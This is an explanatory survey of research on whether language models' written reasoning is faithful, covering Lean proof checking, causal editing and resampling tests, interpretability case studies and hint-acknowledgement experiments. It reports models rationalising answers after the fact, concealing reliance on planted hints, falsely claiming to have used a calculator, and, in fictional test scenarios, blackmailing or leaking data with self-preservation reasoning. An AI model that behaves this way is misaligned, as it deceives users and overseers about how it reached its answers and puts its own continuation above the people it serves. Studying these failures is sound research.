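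The check is worthless if the translator can make any step valid by adding a premise of the form "if A and B are true, Z must be true", as Achilles does in Carroll's dialogue. *VeriCoT* (2025) therefore draws missing premises from the problem's context or from common sense, and flags a step as "ungrounded" if it finds no adequate support. *LogicTrack* checks whether added assumptions are acceptable and whether the premises are consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction. But a language model still judges whether an assumption is acceptable, so the result of the formal check depends on an informal judgment.

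### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Lean takes a theorem and its proof and either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. This is about as certain as checking gets for the statement Lean receives, but that statement and proof may not match those in the written reasoning.

Ordinary mathematical prose leaves some conditions unstated. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A correct Lean translation has to say that the set is not empty, although the English sentence does not. In a pilot study, 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses 227 statements from university textbooks and tests separately whether a translation runs in Lean and whether it keeps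 the original meaning.

Even when a model translates a theorem correctly, its formal proof may not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to translate a short proof into Lean. The theorem correctly states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the written proof factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 when x is 0. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, so Lean's acceptance of that proof did not show that the written one was valid.

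Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They object that Lean checked a different argument from the written one, though they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

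Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FaithSieve* why this happens so easily. If a written proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a capable prover may go straight from a to c and miss any error involving b. *FaithSieve* breaks the proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean separately and scores how well each translation preserves the original meaning. It relies on Lean's result only if that score is high enough. With GPT-5.4, this method found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad proofs, compared with 72.3% when the same model judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. These gains are useful, but the method still depends on a language model to score how well meaning is preserved.

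### Coherence after reinforcement learning

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, which may or may not also improve the written steps. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*. They trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection and tested it on about 1,000 others.

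They had GPT-4o translate each solution into first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and tag four kinds of error: false premises, false rules (including missing steps), arithmetic mistakes and wrongly formatted answers. They called a solution *coherent* if it had no tags. They distinguished coherence from full validity, which they considered impractical to check at scale. When the model made several attempts at a problem, one correct solution without tagged errors was enough.

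When only the trained model answered correctly, about 85% of its results were coherent. When the original model was also correct, up to 96% of the trained model's results were coherent, a consistently higher rate than the original's. Samineni and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the steps more coherent but did not necessarily make the solutions valid or correct, and they warn against treating such gains as proof of better reasoning.

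The warning is sensible, but the experiment supports it less directly than it may seem. It scored coherence only when the final answer was right, so it did not measure whether wrong solutions became more coherent. This also means that the original model scored 0% by definition on the problems that only the trained model solved. The fair comparison is on problems that both models solved.

GPT-4o's tags were also unreliable, agreeing with human labels on only 57.8% of a test set. Half of the solutions in that set had no errors, so a checker that never found an error would have scored 50%. GPT-4o had instructions not to flag an error when in doubt, which would tend to raise the coherence scores of both models. Training therefore seems likely to have improved the steps somewhat, but by an uncertain amount.

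### Two meanings of "faithful"

Some researchers call logical consistency "faithfulness", which makes their results easy to misread. (Work on Lean has yet another use for the word. In *The Faithfulness Gap* it means that a translation preserves a statement's meaning, and in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) that a formal proof follows the written proof's route.)

In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) define "intra-chain faithfulness" in terms of the logical dependencies between a chain's steps and the correctness of their content. To measure it, they cut a chain in two and have a language model write an alternative second half that contains a deliberate error. In one example, the original correctly calculates the side of a triangle as √51, while the altered version confuses two sides and gets 10. A language model then picks one of the two continuations, and the score rises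 the more often it picks the original. A second score reflects the model's confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer.

This may be a good way to choose the better of two solutions. It changes a step and measures how that affects a judge's preference, but it does not test whether the change would have led the original model to a different answer. If a model had already computed £8 and then wrote chain (a) to justify it, the chain could score highly on both measures, because its steps follow and it supports the right answer.

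Sun and colleagues also describe reasoning with a diagram in which the question leads to the written steps and the steps lead to the answer, with no arrow directly from the question to the answer. But a language model still has the question as input when it writes its answer, and may have used it directly. The diagram assumes that the model reached its answer through the written steps, which a test of causal faithfulness would have to establish.

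## How to test whether the written steps caused the answer

The distinction between stepwise and skip-step reasoning comes from *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, whose researchers trained very small transformers, most with only three layers, to write chains like this one:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap round after 96, as the hours on a clock do after 12, and 18 − 19 gives 96 instead of −1. The first expression is the question, the second is the written step and the last number is the answer. Both kinds of model write the same text, but a stepwise model gets 96 from the written step with one subtraction, while a skip-step model gets it directly from the question with a multiplication and a subtraction.

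An experimenter can tell the two processes apart by changing the 18 to 50 and having the model write the answer again. A stepwise model now answers 31, since 50 − 19 = 31, while a skip-step model still answers 96.

### Which process a small model learns

The researchers put deliberate errors into the training data. In some examples they replaced a number in the question with a random one, and in some they replaced the first number of the step, but the answer was always the right one for the original question. If errors affect 10% of the steps and 1% of the questions, a stepwise model will be right about 90% of the time and a skip-step model about 99%. Three combinations gave three different results:

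| Errors in questions | Errors in steps | Process at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | skip-step |
| 10% | 10% | mixed |
| 10% | 1% | stepwise |

In the first case, the model first used the step, reached about 90% accuracy, and switched only later. On the way, it passed through the mixed mode, where the second model stayed. A model in this mode gives the answer if the question and the step agree, and otherwise spreads its guesses over all 97 numbers.

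For each error rate in the questions, models almost always used the step when the error rate in the steps was below a threshold, and skipping rose sharply above it. This threshold was higher than the error rate in the questions, so when the steps' error rate fell between the two, models kept using the step even though skipping it would have been slightly more accurate. When there were no errors, using the step and skipping it both fit the data perfectly, and models still learned to use it.

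The researchers' explanation is that training favours the simpler of two rules that work about equally well, and the step needs one operation while the question needs two. Two further experiments support this. When the question needed three operations, it took more errors in the step before models began to skip it. When the researchers put the simple expression before the longer one, models still answered from the simple one, even though the longer one was now next to the answer, so simplicity mattered rather than position. We can't infer anything about large commercial models from these thresholds, and even in this study the boundaries between modes moved when the researchers changed the random seed.

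### Direct and indirect effects

Two causal routes lead from the question to the answer:

- question → written steps → answer
- question → answer

Sun and colleagues' diagram of reasoning left out the second route. To measure how much each route contributes, researchers use definitions from the study of cause and effect in medicine and social science. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains them with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug has both a direct effect on the disease and an indirect one through the aspirin. To find the direct effect, researchers would give a patient the drug but only as much aspirin as the patient would have taken without it. To find the indirect effect, they would withhold the drug and give as much aspirin as the patient would have taken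 with it.

For a language model, the question takes the place of the drug and the written steps take the place of the aspirin. Let q₀ be the question 2 × 9 − 19 and q₁ the question 5 × 10 − 19, whose answer is 31. Let S(q) be the steps that the model writes for question q, and let P(q, s) be the probability that it answers 31 when its input contains question q and steps s. Then the effects of changing the question from q₀ to q₁ are:

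Total effect = P(q₁, S(q₁)) − P(q₀, S(q₀))

Natural direct effect = P(q₁, S(q₀)) − P(q₀, S(q₀))

Natural indirect effect = P(q₀, S(q₁)) − P(q₀, S(q₀))

The word "natural" means that the steps are ones the model itself would write for one of the two questions. In a *controlled* direct effect, the experimenter picks some steps s and keeps them fixed: P(q₁, s) − P(q₀, s). For the toy models the results are:

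| | Stepwise | Skip-step | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | 1 | about 0.01 |
| Natural indirect effect | 1 | 0 | about 0.01 |

The total effect is the same for all three models because they all answer both questions correctly. They differ in the other two rows. In the mixed column, the direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total, because the model answers 31 only when the question and the step both point to it. The mixed model also shows why an experimenter should look at what an answer changes to. Changing the 18 to 50 will almost certainly change its answer, but usually not to 31.

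Pearl notes that natural effects are hard to measure in people, since nobody can both take a drug and not take it. They are easier to measure in language models, because an experimenter can run the same model on both questions and swap the written steps.

In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers depended on the written steps, and whether they depended directly on the question. They first changed the steps and kept the question the same. Then they kept the steps and changed the question, for instance by adding a remark that suggested a wrong answer.

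| Task | Accuracy with steps unedited | With errors in the steps | With a misleading remark in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit addition | 78.2% | 76.4% | 22.8% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 74.2% | 1.8% | 74.6% |

On the addition task, the model seems to have largely ignored its steps, while on the school problems it relied on them almost completely. Most of the other tasks showed both routes. Bao and colleagues used statistical significance to decide whether a route existed, which is risky with small samples. They found no direct route on one logic task with 204 questions, where the misleading remark lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, but found one on another with 600 questions, where it lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

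### Editing the steps

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several tests that later work has built on. The tests used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In the first test, researchers cut the chain short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the model's answer with the full chain differed from its answer with no chain more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. If the answer is already fixed halfway through the chain, the model did not need the second half to reach it. But when given the full chain, the model may still have used the second half to check its work, or relied on steps there that it could have done without.

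In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the steps to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One problem says that 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the people own at least four. When the other model changed 24% to 20% in the steps, the original model calculated 6% and, as this was not among the options, chose 4.67%. Ranking the tasks by how much the answers depended on the steps gave almost the same order as in the first test. That order had little to do with how much the steps improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the model's answers depended on the steps more than they did in any other task except AQuA.

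The other two tests checked whether a chain might help for reasons other than its stated content. Rewording the chain barely changed accuracy, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its choice of words. Replacing the chain with a row of dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so the extra computing time did not explain the benefit. Lanham and colleagues point out that they could not verify their tests because they had no independent way of knowing how the model reasoned.

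An unchanged answer is hard to interpret when the model can go on writing after the inserted mistake, because it may notice the mistake and put it right. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B additions of two three-digit numbers, altered a number in its working and let it continue. They sorted 60 of the continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Share |
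|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added a needless step that made the error fit the right answer | 10.0% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% |

Comparing only the final answers would group the first, third and fourth rows as cases where the steps made no difference. The third and fourth do look like rationalisation. In one, the model turned an inserted 500 into "252 + 500 − 325" to get back to the correct 427. Openly correcting an error could be part of real reasoning, but Kang and colleagues add that the model might have noticed the error only because it clashed with an answer it already had.

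### Letting the model write the alternative

An inserted sentence may also have little effect because the model would never have written it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore have the model supply its own alternatives. They stop the chain just before a sentence, sample many new continuations and keep those in which the new sentence says something different. Then they compare the final answers with those that follow the original sentence. (The same method can rank the steps of a chain by importance.)

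They compared this *resampling* with ordinary editing in fictional scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail or leak private information. They tried to discourage this behaviour by adding a sentence that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the added sentence weren't there after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones. The resampled sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, so their naturalness might not explain the whole difference.

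A removed idea often comes back a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues call the number of resamplings needed to keep it out its *resilience*, and they measure its effect using only chains from which it is completely absent. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four resamplings and had little effect on the decision to blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and affected the decision more. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are mostly rationalisations. The experiment supports this for the written statements, but it cannot rule out that something like a drive for self-preservation influenced the decision without appearing in the text.

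Resampling can also measure an indirect effect in Pearl's sense. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favours a certain wrong answer, and picked out chains that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the chain, then the first two, and so on, and had it finish 100 times from each point. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint therefore worked at least partly through the written steps, even though it never appeared in them, so an answer can depend on reasoning that is not faithful.

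### Changing the model instead of the text

In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) retrain the model to forget the information in a written step, rather than editing the text. They then ask the question again and have the model answer without writing any steps. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that this test works only for questions where the model gives the same answer with and without written steps.

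Unlike the editing tests, this test checks whether the model relies on the knowledge in a step, whether or not it uses the written text. Suppose a skip-step model forgot that 2 × 9 is 18. It might then get the sum wrong, even though it had never used the written "18". The step would correctly describe a calculation inside the model without having caused the answer. If the answer does not change, Tutek and colleagues see three possible reasons: the retraining failed to remove the real reasoning, the model had several valid ways to reach the answer and lost only one, or the written explanation was unfaithful.

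Researchers can also interfere with a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal features that are active when a model answers directly, when it writes out steps, or both. Switching off the shared features while the model wrote its steps affected its answer nearly as much as switching off all the features active then, so those active only during written reasoning added almost nothing. This suggests that the two ways of answering rely on much the same internal mechanisms. The written steps could still be useful, because those mechanisms could be processing them.

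### When any one of several steps is enough

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models, including commercial ones whose internal workings outsiders cannot inspect. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call *necessity*. They also gave the model the question with only one sentence of the reasoning and recorded how often it still gave the original answer, which they call *sufficiency*. For Claude Opus 4.6-R on 486 medical exam questions, necessity was 1.7% and sufficiency was 88.9%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reasoning of this kind is decorative.

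In the main example, a man develops mottled skin on his feet and kidney damage two weeks after a heart procedure, and his blood contains an unusual number of one type of white cell. Claude writes eleven steps and diagnoses a blockage caused by cholesterol. Deleting the step about the white cells would probably leave the answer unchanged, because the other findings support the same diagnosis. The same would be true of a good doctor's reasoning. Any ten of the eleven steps may be enough to reach the diagnosis, and the last step also names it, so a model given that step can copy the answer. Deleting one step at a time cannot distinguish this overdetermination from a case in which none of the steps matters.

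The sufficiency figure is also hard to interpret. The question stays in the prompt, so when Claude gives the original answer after seeing one step, it may have worked out the answer from the question alone. Comparing these results with Claude's answers to the same questions without any steps would show how much the single step added.

Basu and Chakraborty argue against redundancy as an explanation, but they reverse an inequality. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% when judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, and they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which they reject as absurd. But if necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1 divided by necessity, so 1,000 is the largest number of routes allowed, not the smallest.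 Two routes would be enough, because at least one would survive the deletion of any single step.

Their most striking positive result also needs caution. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6% on the film reviews, and Basu and Chakraborty take this as evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps. But with only two possible answers, a model that ignored the review and guessed would match its original answer about half the time. A sufficiency of 1.6% therefore suggests that something went wrong, perhaps that many replies were empty or unreadable. Earlier in the same project, a fault in the program that read Claude's answers on another task produced a necessity of 73%, which fell to 3.5% after a correction. Unreadable replies count as changed answers and so raise necessity, so they cannot explain Claude's low score on the medical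 questions.

### Testing a step with and without the others

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish steps that are all needed for the answer ("and") from steps that are each enough alone ("or"). A deletion test detects only the first kind. To detect both kinds, their *True Thinking Score* tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in them.

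Let y be the model's final answer, s the step, C the steps before it, and s′ and C′ versions of these with slightly altered numbers. After each combination the experimenter makes the model answer at once and notes the probability of y:

Necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

Sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose a model calculates the change for the four pens in the usual way, then checks the answer by noting that each pen leaves £2 out of £5, and 4 × £2 = £8. In this example, with invented figures, it might answer £8 with probability 0.98 when everything is intact and 0.96 when only the check contains an error. The necessity of the check is then 0.02, so the check would appear unimportant in a deletion test. If the main calculation contains errors, the model might answer £8 with probability 0.70 when the check is right and 0.10 when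 it is wrong. The sufficiency is then 0.60, and the score, which is the average of necessity and sufficiency, is 0.31.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to three small reasoning models. For a Qwen model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average score was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of the steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Of the sentences in which the models appeared to check their own work, about 12% for the Qwen model and 21% for a Nemotron model scored below 0.005, which means they had almost no effect. They conclude that most written steps are decorative.

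The 2.3% figure probably exaggerates how few steps affect the answer. The score averages two numbers that are each at most 1, so a step that matters only as an alternative route to the answer, with a necessity of zero, can score at most 0.5. A cut-off of 0.7 excludes every such step, although the score was designed to find them.

A second problem is that the method may underrate early steps in long solutions. The experimenter asks for the answer right after the step being tested, before the model has written any later steps. Forty lines before the end of a hard problem, the model may have almost no chance of guessing the answer, whether the current line is right or wrong. That line would then score close to zero even if every later line depended on it. Later steps did score higher on average, which is consistent with this problem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss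 some of the ways a step affects the answer.

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to make models use a step more or less. They added the average difference between the activations for high-scoring and low-scoring steps to the activations for an erroneous step that the model had not been using. On one set of competition problems, this changed the Qwen model's answer from correct to wrong in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. This is good evidence that the score reflects something real inside the model. But they counted any wrong answer, so some of these changes might reflect general disruption rather than use of the erroneous step.

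### Tests that change what they measure

Kang and colleagues also examine what happens inside GPT-OSS-20B when someone edits its working. The model adds 111 and 435 by writing 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546. If an experimenter changes the second 511 to 611, a model that relies on this number should write 641 next. The model followed such edits 39.3% of the time, averaged over five points in the working. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it followed an altered version about half the time. Kang and colleagues interpret the other half as cases where the model had settled its answer independently of the text. But the text still contained 541 + 5, so the model might instead have added those numbers again.

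They suspected that the model had used its steps before the edit and stopped because of it. To test this, they looked at *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens. They recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other additions with no edits, then forced it to use these patterns while it processed an edited chain. For the second addition in the working, the results were:

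| Attention | Answers that followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from edited chains | 14.7% |
| Fixed to patterns from unedited chains | 73.3% |

The middle row shows that fixing attention does not by itself make the model follow the edit. A related experiment inserted the altered number at different layers of the model, with the largest effect in layers 5 to 19. This fits the idea that the model detects inconsistencies in the early layers and then relies less on the altered number.

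If so, an experimenter who edits the text and sees no change may be observing a backup process that the edit set off. The model might well have used the step without the edit. Fixing attention has its own risks, because it prevents the model from making some of its usual comparisons. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which interfering with a model's activations switched on normally dormant routes, which would make a step look more important than it was. The 73.3% is therefore not a clean measurement of ordinary reasoning either. It comes from three-digit addition, which the model may be able to do without writing anything down.

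## Valid steps that leave out or disguise what settled the answer

A model's explanation of a sum can be correct in every line and still describe a calculation the model did not do. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

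Schools teach this method, and the arithmetic is right. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's internal computation, they found it had reached 95 another way.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues first trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. The substitute consists of *features*, internal signals that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped which features influenced which others in producing the answer. Such a map is only a hypothesis about the original model. They tested maps by suppressing some of the features in the original and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

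For 36 + 59, the map shows two calculations running in parallel. One makes a rough estimate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features behind the 95 in the conversation where Claude went on to explain its answer.

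Claude's account is partly right, because Claude did combine the 6 and the 9. But the map shows no carrying and no separate sum of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add by a different process, so its explanations need not match its method.

Claude wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have caused the 95. A reader who took "I added the ones" and "carried the 1" as a record of what happened would be mistaken, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. The reply is faultless as a justification, though, and one could defend Claude by saying that people often treat "how did you get that?" as a request for one.

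### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another experiment, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and it wrote its steps before the final answer. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Claude cannot calculate such a cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

The map shows that Claude got 0.8 by combining the suggested 4 with the knowledge that it would next multiply by 5, in effect dividing 4 by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude wrote steps that led to the new one. In the same test on an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, Claude took the square root of 64 and got 8 whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

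The multiplication in the cosine problem is correct, but Claude shows no working for the cosine itself. The reader has to take 0.8 as a premise, and the reasoning would pass a check of whether each line follows from the last. A calculator gives a cosine of about 0.755 (with 23423 in radians). Some premises are harder to look up, and if a model chose an estimate or a half-remembered fact to suit an answer, a reader might have no quick way to find out.

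Claude may well have got its final 4 by multiplying the written 0.8 by 5. If so, editing the 0.8 would change the answer, and the tests in the previous section would correctly show that the answer depended on that step. The reader would still be wrong about the source of the 0.8, which looks calculated but actually came from the user.

Without a suggested answer, Claude said that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of any calculation, though they cannot rule out one that their method missed. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. It also did not explain why Claude turned to the user's answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding one of these maps takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of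 a few dozen words. These are well-examined single cases in an older model, so we can't infer from them how common such reasoning is.

### Right answers with a planted guess

Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie looked for the same problem in more models in *Correct but Incomplete*, using only the written text. They tested six small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two versions of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, on 450 questions divided equally among school science, school arithmetic and yes/no questions of fact. Each model answered every question twice, once unchanged and once with the correct answer added as a guess from the user. Both times, it had to write its reasoning before its answer.

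The guess raised accuracy by between about 3 and 58 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. Richards and colleagues then took 30 cases per model in which a wrong answer had become right, 180 in all, and read the explanations. They counted an explanation as acknowledging the guess if it started from the guess or explicitly checked the reasoning against it. If it did neither, they asked whether its steps were consistent and sufficient to reach the stated answer. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers:

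| Model | Explanations that left out the guess (of 30) | Logically valid ones among these |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30 | 14 (47%) |
| DeepSeek-LLaMA 8B | 29 | 17 (59%) |
| OLMo 7B | 30 | 11 (37%) |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 27 | 15 (56%) |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| Mistral 8B | 29 | 15 (52%) |

Of the 180 explanations, 173 left out the guess, and 87 of those were valid. A reader who checked the logic would have rejected the other 86. But the valid ones looked like ordinary correct solutions, even though the model had got the same questions wrong without the guess.

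Richards and colleagues say this shows only that such explanations exist. One of the researchers did all the marking. The models were small, the questions were easy, and the sample contained only cases where the guess had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The researchers say there is currently no reliable way to estimate how often the same thing happens with ordinary questions.

Without the guess, all six models got fewer than 44% of the yes/no questions right, and OLMo got only 10%, although tossing a coin would get about half right. Qwen's 15% on the science questions is also worse than choosing at random among the four options. Many of the "wrong" answers were therefore probably missing or in a form that the marking program could not read. In some cases, the guess may have helped by prompting the model to give a usable answer rather than by telling it the answer.

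Even where the guess did supply the answer, the experiment does not establish how. The model might have copied the guess and invented the steps, or the guess might have led it to try again and find a correct solution, which then produced the answer. Richards and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is "structurally post-hoc", meaning that models produce it after they have settled on an answer. Their experiment doesn't support a claim that general, because they never changed the written steps to see whether the answers depended on them.

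### The same question in reverse

Planting a guess creates an artificial situation. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions without planting a guess, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in separate conversations. They removed ambiguous pairs and pairs where the two things were equal, so one answer had to be yes and the other no.

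Some models nevertheless answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave reasonable-looking arguments each time. One way they did this was by changing the facts. To take an invented example, suppose a model has to say whether one film came out later than another:

| Question | Dates the model gives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was film A released later than film B? | A: 1994; B: 1993 | Yes |
| Was film B released later than film A? | A: 1992; B: 1993 | Yes |

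Both arguments are valid, but at least one has a false premise. A reader who saw only one conversation would have to look up the dates to check its premises. Comparing the two conversations immediately reveals an error, because they give different dates for film A.

Models also changed the standard they applied from one question to the next. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. It explained, correctly, that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any practical sense.

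Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten attempts at each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no. Finally, the version it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean. These conditions exclude most random mistakes.

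By this measure, the rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 1.84% without extended reasoning and 0.04%, or two pairs, with a small reasoning budget. The rate rose slightly with a much larger budget. The model then sometimes reasoned for longer and made up grounds for a yes or no on questions where it had previously said it lacked the information to answer.

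These figures are lower than those in earlier versions of the paper, which ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, because Arcuschin and colleagues have since removed more of the ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. That is much less than GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%, but these pairs could account for all the unfaithful pairs of the best models.

The other cases are rationalisation if the model settled on its answer before the dates. A model with a tendency to say yes might choose dates that fit. But the wording of a question might affect which date the model recalls, and that date might then determine the answer. The written reasoning would then be faithful, because it would correctly report the wrong date that led to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they have not settled which of these happens.

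They do have some evidence for rationalisation. For the typical model with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, the argument changed but the facts did not in 18% of the pairs. Differences in recall of facts cannot explain these cases, though the wording might have suggested a different argument. They also found signs of the bias inside the models before any reasoning began, and the next section examines this kind of evidence. *Post Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes a more direct test, in which researchers altered the internal activity of a small model, Gemma-2 9B, to push it towards a wrong answer. The model sometimes invented false facts to support that answer, so the answer can determine the premises, at least when someone forces it on the model.

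### How often models mention a hint

Many researchers measure faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student mentions the note when explaining the choice. The test counts only cases where the hint changes the answer, since a model that ignores the hint has no use of it to report.

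In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and 10,276 answers changed to match a hint that appeared in the text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

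The improvement on the earlier figures is less clear than it seems, because Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8% instead of 39%. Young's hints were more explicit and may have been easier to mention, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the two judges may have applied different standards. The choice of judge clearly matters. Young also classified the same reasoning with a program that searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models:

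| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

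When the hint is a professor's opinion, the two methods differ by more than 43 points. This is probably because Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the keyword search accepted any mention of it. A model could write that the professor favours B, then argue for B on other grounds without admitting that the professor's view affected its choice. Readers could then miss the influence almost as easily as if the model had never mentioned the professor.

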